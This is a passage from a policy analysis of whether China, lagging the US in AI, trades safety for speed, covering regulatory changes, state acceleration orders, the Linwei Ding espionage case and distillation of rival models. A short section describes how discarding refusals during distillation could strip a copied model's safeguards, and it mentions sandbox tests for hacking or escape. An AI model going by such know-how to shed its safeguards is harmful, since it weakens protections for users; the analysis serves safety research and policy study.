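The United States dropped a rule that was aimed much more directly at catastrophic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, so the revocation can't have been a response to that model. As far as its officials knew, the United States was comfortably ahead in AI at the time.

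China's closest equivalent is the clause that disappeared from its filing standard later that year. The United States lost more, because its order had required reports, while the Chinese clause only called for companies to pay attention. Washington has since tightened control too. Its June 2026 order to keep foreigners off two Anthropic models was much more forceful than anything in the Chinese filing rules, although it applied to one company and officials soon reversed it.

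The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 by up to 16 months. The proposal kept the Act's duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable general models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. So Europe, which is also behind in AI but isn't a military rival of the United States, sought to relax rules for everyday uses while keeping those on catastrophic risk. Companies everywhere complain about the cost of compliance, and a weak economy makes governments more willing to listen.

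Between 2023 and 2025, China and the United States eased some of their AI rules, and the European Commission proposed easing some of Europe's. Because all three moved in the same direction, China's softer measures are weak evidence that it was under pressure from being behind. The clearest retreat on catastrophic risk came from the United States, which was in the lead.

### Rule changes that would count for more

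The changes below would be more informative than another softened content rule:

| Change in China | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The regulator lowers the 90% pass mark | Looser control of content, with little bearing on catastrophe |
| It lets a leading lab launch a new model through the registration route | A real loss of scrutiny, and a stronger sign if it comes soon after new chip controls |
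| It admits a powerful AI agent to a sandbox without tests for hacking or escape | Officials are accepting a serious risk to gain time |
| It adds hacking, weapons or loss of control to the filing tests, with separate pass marks | Evidence against recklessness, because it slows the labs down |
| It requires an assessment before a developer publishes weights | Stronger evidence against recklessness, since weights can't be recalled |

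Framework 3.0 already describes most of the dangers that the last two changes would cover, and the regulator that guided it also runs the filing system. That regulator could turn the guidance into tests by revising the national standard. The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes the timing of such a revision informative. If Beijing adds the tests in 2027, while its labs are losing access to foreign data centers, it will be accepting a delay when delay sets them back most.

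## Read state orders to speed up

A government can also make developers hurry without changing any rule, by ordering companies, officials or the armed forces to move faster. China and the United States have both published such orders. Leaders who want speed don't necessarily want fewer tests, so an analyst has to look at what an order requires, by when, and how it affects safety checks.

### Five features to code

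*Coding* means answering the same questions about every text, so that a Chinese plan and an American memo get equal treatment. In the scheme below, a higher code means the text looks more like a trade of safety for speed.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Wide use of AI | Both, or unclear | AI at or beyond the world's frontier |
| Deadline | None | A date for a broad national goal | A date for launching or fielding particular systems |
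| Stakes | None | General support or regular assessment | Budgets, contracts or careers depend on speed |
| Review | Kept or strengthened | A vague promise to ease it | Officials may shorten or waive it |
| Safety duty | A named body can stop a launch | A duty with no clear enforcer | No duty |

It matters whether a state orders wider use of AI or a push to reach the frontier. A country can spread AI widely using models that developers have already tested, but reaching the frontier takes new models whose dangers nobody knows yet. Wide use still carries its own risks, especially in power grids or weapons.

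Adding up the codes would be a mistake. A text that scores 2 for target and deadline but 0 for review requires fast work with full testing. The worrying combination is a short deadline, heavy stakes and a review that officials can waive.

### What Beijing has ordered

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's cabinet, the State Council, admitted that the country was behind in AI. The plan aimed at the frontier, with China catching up by 2020 and becoming the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, instead set its numerical targets for the use of AI. Under these targets, smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

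The plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in this direction. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of all 30 mentions of AI in the document, finds that the plan focuses on putting AI to productive use. The plan does call for exploring paths toward general AI, a term that had rarely appeared in national policy, but it sets no date for doing so.

None of these deadlines would force a lab to skip a test. The 2017 plan set targets for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, a little over 20% a year. It also set a goal of 10 trillion yuan for related industries by 2030. In March 2026 the head of China's economic planning agency cited a projection for AI-related industries with the same amount and date. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, neither ChatGPT nor the chip controls led Beijing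 to raise its ambitions.

The 70% target is also less demanding than it sounds. The State Council didn't say how to measure it, but the number of people using generative AI is a rough guide. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports over 700 million users in June 2026, about half the population and 98 million more than six months earlier. At that pace, the share would reach 70% around the end of 2027 without any extra push.

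Chinese five-year plans separate binding targets, which governments have to meet, from anticipatory ones, which they expect markets to mostly deliver. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by an EU project on Chinese law, lists 20 main indicators, eight of them binding. None measures how capable Chinese AI models are. The closest is an anticipatory target to raise the digital economy's share of national output from 10.5% to 12.5%. Raising forest cover from 25.1% to 25.8% is a binding target, so on paper officials have a firmer duty to do that than to help a lab catch up with OpenAI.

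AI Plus comes closer to rewarding people. It encourages universities to count open-source contributions toward students' credits and academics' recognition, which rewards publishing but not publishing quickly.

### Read the safety clauses too

All three Chinese documents pair growth with safety:

| Text | Growth | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | "world-leading levels" by 2030 | "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" |
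| AI Plus, 2025 | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | AI applications should be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy" |
| Five-year plan, 2026 | "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" | Stronger "algorithm registration, transparency management, and security assessment" |

The clauses go beyond these phrases. The 2017 plan called for China to be able to assess and control AI's security by 2025. AI Plus calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and the five-year plan calls for managing risk over a system's whole life. But the safety passages don't name a body that can stop a launch, and AI Plus relies on "government guidance and industry self-discipline". The internet regulator can use the filing system to block a public chatbot, mostly over content.

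The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against attackers, and translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, choose between the two case by case. An order to strengthen *anquan* may therefore be about data theft or political stability rather than accidents. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds only three specific dangers mentioned in the new plan: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

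Two phrases in AI Plus could point to weaker checks. AI Plus tells officials to "optimize" security assessment and filing, which could mean making them easier or making them better. The second meaning seems more likely, because the five-year plan, which came seven months later, refers to strengthening security assessment. AI Plus also calls for better systems of "fault tolerance" for new applications, which could protect officials whose careful trials fail, but could also protect officials who never ran a trial.

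In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang called for "a relaxed environment" for the AI industry. His call is the vaguest of the Chinese texts because it names no rule, date or system. The Diplomat still sees the looser policy of that spring as mainly a way to build up Chinese capabilities against US chip restrictions, though it also mentions the slowing economy.

The five-year plan is a better test of how the controls affected Beijing's orders because, as DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out, it is the first since they began. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", whereas a government that felt shut out might have ordered a crash program. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) notes that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other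 technologies, but adds that many researchers noticed an air of confidence. In the race models, a laggard gambles when waiting looks hopeless, so confidence is reassuring, but only mildly, because leaders also write such plans to reassure their own public.

### What Washington has ordered

The American equivalent of AI Plus is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025. The White House wrote that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", which is a more direct claim to the frontier than anything in AI Plus. In the plan's headings, it promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" and to invest in interpretability, control and robustness. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes plans to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. So each government asked for both speed and safety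 in a single document.

A memo from the US Department of War (2026), as the defense department now calls itself, goes much further. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and in a bureaucracy the word can also mean agreement between offices. The practical instructions are clearer:

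- The department's AI office must arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- Seven leading projects report their deployment speed every month and have six months to show a first result. Future funding for AI efforts depends mainly on how much people use the systems and how they affect missions.
- The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to eliminate, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law.

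This is limited evidence, because the board can't waive laws and the 30 days start only after a developer has released a model, presumably after finishing its own tests. A newer model may also be more reliable than the one it replaces. But the memo doesn't balance the pressure for speed with a duty to check how the AI behaves.

Washington added some checks five months later, when an executive order of June 2, 2026 created a way for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment, with classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), stresses that the order only encourages early access and expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

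President Trump pulled an earlier version of that order over worries that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The leading state therefore at least delayed a safety measure for fear of losing ground. If China made a similar decision, many people would cite it as evidence of recklessness.

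Later in June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet, describes orders to adopt AI faster and to make sure systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable. The safety duty is real, but the people who must meet it have also been told to adopt AI faster.

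### Why an order to accelerate proves little

Coded by the scheme, the texts look like this. Cells are blank where the available wording doesn't settle the code.

| Text | Target | Deadline | Stakes | Review | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: 2017 plan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| China: "relaxed environment", 2024 | 1 | | | 1 | |
| China: AI Plus, 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China: five-year plan, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
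| US: AI Action Plan, 2025 | 2 | | | 1 | 1 |
| US: Department of War memo, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| US: executive order, June 2026 | | | | 0 | 1 |
| US: national security memorandum, June 2026 | 1 | | | | 1 |

The memo stands out partly because it is a military document, while the Chinese texts are mostly civilian. Comparing AI Plus with the AI Action Plan is fairer, and those two differ mainly in their targets.

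A state's order to speed up AI work is weak evidence that it is trading safety for speed, because nearly every government that takes AI seriously issues such orders. Suppose a state that is behind would publish one 95% of the time if it were reckless and 90% of the time if it were an ordinary competitor. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so an order raises a 20% probability of recklessness to only 21%. We know the figure for ordinary competitors is high because the leading state, which isn't trying to catch up with anyone, has issued several such orders.

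The same reasoning makes more alarming features weaker evidence too. Before January 2026, an analyst might have guessed that 30% of reckless laggards would create a board to waive testing requirements, against 5% of other states. The ratio would have been 6, so a Chinese board of that kind would have raised the probability of recklessness from 20% to 60%. Now that the leading state has created one, 15% might be a better guess for other states. The ratio falls to 2, and a Chinese board would raise the probability to only 33%.

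Hegseth's memo repeatedly describes military AI as a race, so the United States may not be an ordinary competitor either. But the United States is ahead, so the memo isn't evidence that being behind makes a state reckless.

### Orders and conduct

Companies may speed up before the state orders them to. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its 2017 targets. An analyst who credited the government's 2017 plan for a burst of activity in 2018 would have been at least partly wrong. That plan calls for AI development to be "market-dominant", with companies choosing the technology.

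Companies can also slow down under an order to speed up, so published orders can be a poor guide to their decisions. MiniMax restricted M4 and DeepSeek published its release policy while AI Plus was in force. In the United States, OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed a training run while the government was calling for faster progress.

Local officials may do more than the central government asks. Suppose Beijing wants 70% adoption by 2027. A province promises 80% to look good, a city in that province promises 90% a year early, and a hospital director there gets three months to put an AI agent on every ward. The director skips the trial period. Nobody in Beijing ordered that. It happened because officials compete with each other, and they would do so even if China led the world in AI.

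AI Plus leaves room for over-fulfilment by telling every region and department to adapt it to local conditions and deliver "tangible results". Ministries also turn it into their own targets. A later manufacturing policy, which CSET translated, calls for three to five general-purpose models to be in deep use across the sector. The five-year plan warns against government projects built too far ahead of need, which shows that Beijing knows about the danger of overdoing things, at least in construction. To find over-fulfilment, an analyst has to read provincial and city plans and check whether their dates are earlier than the national ones.

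Published orders reveal least about military programs, which are closest to what the race models mean by deployment. Hegseth's memo refers to a classified annex whose projects must also speed up. China's 2017 plan calls for AI technology to be "quickly embedded" in defense innovation, and Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the new five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems. An outsider can't learn from either Chinese phrase what tests a weapon has to pass. Both careful and reckless governments keep such orders secret, so finding none in public proves little.

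Secrecy can also hide caution. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the administration has completed the framework for early access to models. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the government still hadn't published it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. If that is accurate, American developers face a stricter check than the voluntary wording of the June order suggests, and an analyst who codes only the published order would underestimate how strict Washington is.

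### The order that would count

An instruction to launch a particular system by a certain date, although its safety review is unfinished, would be much stronger evidence. Small differences in wording change what such an order shows, as in these invented examples:

| Instruction to a lab | What it shows |
|---|---|
| "Launch by October 1", when tests should end in August | An ordinary deadline |
| "Launch by October 1", with extra staff to finish the tests | Speed bought with money |
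| "Launch by October 1", and officials keep the date after learning that the tests will overrun | Probably a trade, if the lab launches without finishing them |
| "Launch by October 1 even if the hacking tests are unfinished" | A trade of safety for speed |
| The same, "because the Americans launch in November" | A trade made because of the rivalry |

The unfinished review also has to concern a serious danger, not just political content, and someone has to confirm that the lab obeyed.

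Of the published texts, Hegseth's memo comes closest to this pattern, but it is a general rule and doesn't name a system with an unfinished review. If the military needs 50 days to test a new model for planning battles and starts when the model comes out, the 30-day limit leaves 20 days of testing undone. Staff could meet the limit by starting before the release, if the developer gives them access, or by adding testers. The Barrier Removal Board could also waive the remaining tests, and only that would trade safety for speed. An analyst would therefore learn more from the board's monthly decisions than from the memo.

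In China, a good time to look for orders to speed up is the end of 2027, the first AI Plus deadline. Ministries and cities will want to report that they have passed the 70% target, and some may tell hospitals or power companies to switch on AI agents before security assessments are finished. Such an order would show officials trading safety for speed. An analyst would need more evidence to attribute it to China's lag behind the United States, such as a reference to American progress or new chip controls.

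## Weigh espionage and copying from rival models

A state that is behind can also try to take what it lacks from the leader. Stealing a chip design isn't a cut in safety testing, though it can look like desperation. It shows that somebody wants to catch up and is willing to break rules to do so.

Theft and untested releases also put different people at risk. A thief harms the victim and may face prison or sanctions, while a dangerous model can harm the country that releases it. A government that is willing to steal may therefore still refuse to release an untested model.

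Stolen knowledge can make a lab either more careful or less careful. Suppose a lab plans to save two months by dropping its hacking tests, then steals a design that saves it three months. It no longer needs to drop the tests. Another lab might use the same design to train a model too powerful for its few testers to assess. The effect depends largely on what the lab stole. In the race models, knowledge that makes a technology safer changes a laggard's choice differently from knowledge that only makes it more powerful.

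### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-known recent case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

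The documents described the chips, network cards and software that let thousands of processors work together as a supercomputer for training and running AI models. The Justice Department doesn't list any model weights among them. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), so the secrets also mattered to competition within the United States.

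Prosecutors put the theft at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's smaller figure probably covers only the pages that contain trade secrets.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In November 2023 he presented his start-up in Beijing at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to The Wire China (2026). His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

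Even if Ding had built the supercomputer, the effect on safety would have been unclear. A lab that tests little because it lacks computing power could have used the machine to run more tests, or to train a larger model without testing any more than before.

### The missing link to the Chinese state

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had cited China's AI policies to investors and applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". They also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and AI chips.

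A jury took three hours to convict the former Google worker on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Four days later, *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from the think tank FDD, described the theft as "on behalf of the Chinese government".

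In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. The espionage convictions failed largely because Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with state entities came from that September and later. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the fall.

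Chhabria also wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that Ding later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In June, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which doesn't sound like the work of an intelligence service.

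On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

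In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected and denied any link between the country's AI achievements and stolen trade secrets. The sanctions are a US government decision about five companies, so they don't supply the evidence of a state link that Chhabria found lacking.

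An analyst could give a possible state link some weight without proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the evidence fits a man who wanted to get rich better than a state operation. Chinese policy may still have played a part, because a government that offers money and status for AI projects gives people a reason to steal even if no official asks them to.

### What a charge shows about the state

Even a conviction for economic espionage wouldn't show that a state had ordered the theft. When Ding tried to have the charges dismissed before trial, Chhabria ruled that the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same conclusion in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024). A Justice Department win on appeal would therefore be stronger evidence of Ding's intentions than of Beijing's.

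Many thefts involve no foreign state. The Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports that Anthony Levandowski admitted stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car program. His sentence was longer than Ding's, but his case doesn't suggest that the United States was gambling to catch up in AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* describes another case, a conspiracy to steal chip design data.

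Sending data abroad doesn't show that a state was involved. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and transferring confidential data to places including Iran. It lists charges of conspiracy, theft, attempted theft and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. An analyst would still need to know who in Iran received the data.

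A charge of acting as a foreign government's agent makes a much more direct claim. In a case unrelated to AI, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with being unregistered agents of their government and linked them to an intelligence network of its Ministry of State Security. These cases can be ranked by what prosecutors would have to show:

| What prosecutors show | What it says about the state |
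|---|---|
| Someone stole for a company or for personal gain | Nothing |
| Someone sent stolen data to another country | Little, until it is clear who received it |
| The thief meant to benefit a foreign government | The government may have been an attractive customer, but may not have known |
| The thief worked as a government's agent | The state was involved |

Chip smuggling belongs on a separate list because smuggling cases show that Chinese buyers want more chips than export controls allow, but not how those buyers handle safety. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China.

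### The arrest at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint says cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times when the engineer had no permission to use it, and later recorded the engineer checking the place where the device had been. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

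The complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for. A foreign state might have wanted them, but so might a competitor, an investor or someone acting alone. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer is a Saudi national, but citizenship isn't evidence that someone works for a government, and Saudi Arabia isn't the lagging state in question. The arrest should therefore not affect judgments about whether China is reckless unless investigators show who was meant to receive the recordings. The Ding case is a good reason to wait, since even a jury's finding of a state link was later overturned.

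### Why counting cases misleads

A rise in AI theft cases after new chip controls doesn't by itself show that theft increased, because the number of cases also depends on how hard investigators look. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) reports that the Justice and Commerce Departments set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to stop illegal exports of sensitive technology to hostile states. If thefts held steady at 40 a year and the share leading to charges rose from 5% to 15%, the number of cases would triple from two to six. Because the strike force began four months after the first chip controls, such a rise could easily look like a reaction to the controls.

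Cases also appear long after the theft. Ding's timeline shows how long:

| Event | Date | Time since the uploads began |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads begin | May 2022 | |
| First US controls on advanced chips | October 2022 | 5 months |
| First indictment | March 2024 | 22 months |
| Conviction on all counts | January 2026 | 44 months |
| Acquittal on the espionage counts | August 2026 | 51 months |

It is better to date an espionage case by when the theft began than by its verdict. Ding's verdict came after several rounds of chip controls, but he started before the first one, so the controls can't have prompted his theft. Dating cases this way will always make the most recent years look too quiet, because cases take years to reach a verdict. At the pace of Ding's case, a theft that began in mid-2026 would reach a verdict in early 2030.

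How a case is classified can also change. A list of state-linked AI thefts compiled in February 2026 would have included Ding, one compiled in September would have left him out, and he could be added again after the appeal. Counting charges is even less reliable, because all 14 charges against him concerned the same seven categories of secrets.

American court records also show mainly thefts from American companies. Those companies have the most advanced AI, so they would attract most thieves even if every state spied equally hard. States that are ahead have reasons to spy too, if only to find out how close their rivals are. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the copying of their models, which suggests US agencies already watch Chinese labs.

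Most capable states would probably spy on a rival's AI, so learning that a state does so is weak evidence that it is trading safety for speed. For example, if 95% of reckless laggards and 85% of ordinary competitors would spy (these numbers are invented), the likelihood ratio is about 1.12, and a 20% probability of recklessness rises to only 22%.

### Copying through distillation

Distillation needs only a rival model's answers, not its weights. The White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. But "China" could mean one company, several companies or the government. To use the accusation as an indicator, an analyst would have to know which labs were involved and whether officials encouraged them.

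People also disagree about whether to call distillation theft. It helps to separate four situations:

| What a lab does | What it most resembles |
|---|---|
| Trains a small model on the answers of its own larger one | Ordinary development |
| Trains on the answers of a rival's open-weight model | Permitted or not, depending on the license |
| Trains on the answers of a closed model whose terms forbid this | Breach of contract |
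| Copies weights or secret files from a rival's computers | Theft |

None of these is itself a cut in safety, even if it saves a lab months of work.

An accusation that gives the number of accounts or exchanges is easier to check than a general one, but a large number can mislead. If a lab collected 10 million answers averaging 1,500 tokens each, it would have 15 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion Moonshot used to continue pretraining Kimi K2.5. The answers couldn't replace pretraining, but they might help a great deal in post-training, where developers use much less data. A count alone also doesn't show what the answers were for, since a company that builds a popular product on someone else's model may send that model millions of questions too.

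### Does distillation leave the safeguards behind?

A distilled model may gain the abilities of its source model without the safeguards. Distillation clearly doesn't copy separate filters, which run outside the source model. Whether the new model learns to refuse harmful requests depends on which of the source's answers the lab trains it on.

Suppose a lab collects 100,000 answers from a rival's model, of which 97,000 solve programming problems and 3,000 are refusals. If the lab only wants a model that programs better, it may discard the refusals and train only on the 97,000 solutions. If it keeps the refusals, its model may learn some caution along with the skill. In either case, the lab can add its own safety training.

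CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 don't settle the question, because outsiders don't know how much of the model's caution, if any, came from another model.

A controlled experiment on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, would be more useful. Researchers could take three copies of one open-weight model and train the first on another model's answers including refusals, the second on the same answers without refusals, and the third on answers written by people. They could then compare how well each copy programs and how often it refuses dangerous requests. If only the second copy lost its safeguards, the cause would be the missing refusals and not distillation in general.

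A lab that distills a rival's model could still trade safety for speed if it skipped tests because the source model had already passed them. Those results don't carry over, since the new model has different weights and lacks the original filters. A technical report that relied on another company's tests would be a warning sign, especially if the lab had tested its earlier models itself.

A crackdown on distillation could also serve as a natural experiment, much like a new chip control. If American companies cut off a Chinese lab that had relied on their models, the lab would suddenly find it harder to keep up. If it soon shortened its testing, that would suggest it was trading safety for speed, while slower releases with the usual tests would suggest it was not.

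### The theft that would count

Stolen model weights are a finished model that the thief can run almost at once, whereas stolen chip designs like those Ding took are years away from a working AI system. But the thief's staff didn't build the model and may know little about its weaknesses. The original developer's tests only partly make up for this, because they covered the model with its original filters and in its intended uses.

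What happens after such a theft matters more than the theft itself:

| After taking the weights | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A lab studies the model and uses what it learns in its own work | A wish to catch up, with no sign yet of a safety trade |
| A lab tests the model for two months, then releases it | A readiness to break rules, but some care about safety |
| A company releases it within days, without new tests | A careless company, and possibly a careless state if officials were involved |
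| The armed forces start using it within weeks, without new tests | A state that is trading safety for speed |

As an invented example, suppose 30% of reckless laggards and 15% of ordinary competitors would steal a leading model's weights. Theft alone then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of recklessness from 20% to 33%. If 10% of reckless laggards and 1% of ordinary competitors would both steal the weights and put them into military use untested, the two acts together have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability from 20% to 71%.

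Military use of a stolen model would be hard to observe, but a public release would be easier to judge than usual if the date of the theft is known, because that date caps how long the lab could have tested the model. If someone took the weights on March 1 and a lab released the model on March 10, the lab had at most nine days to test it.
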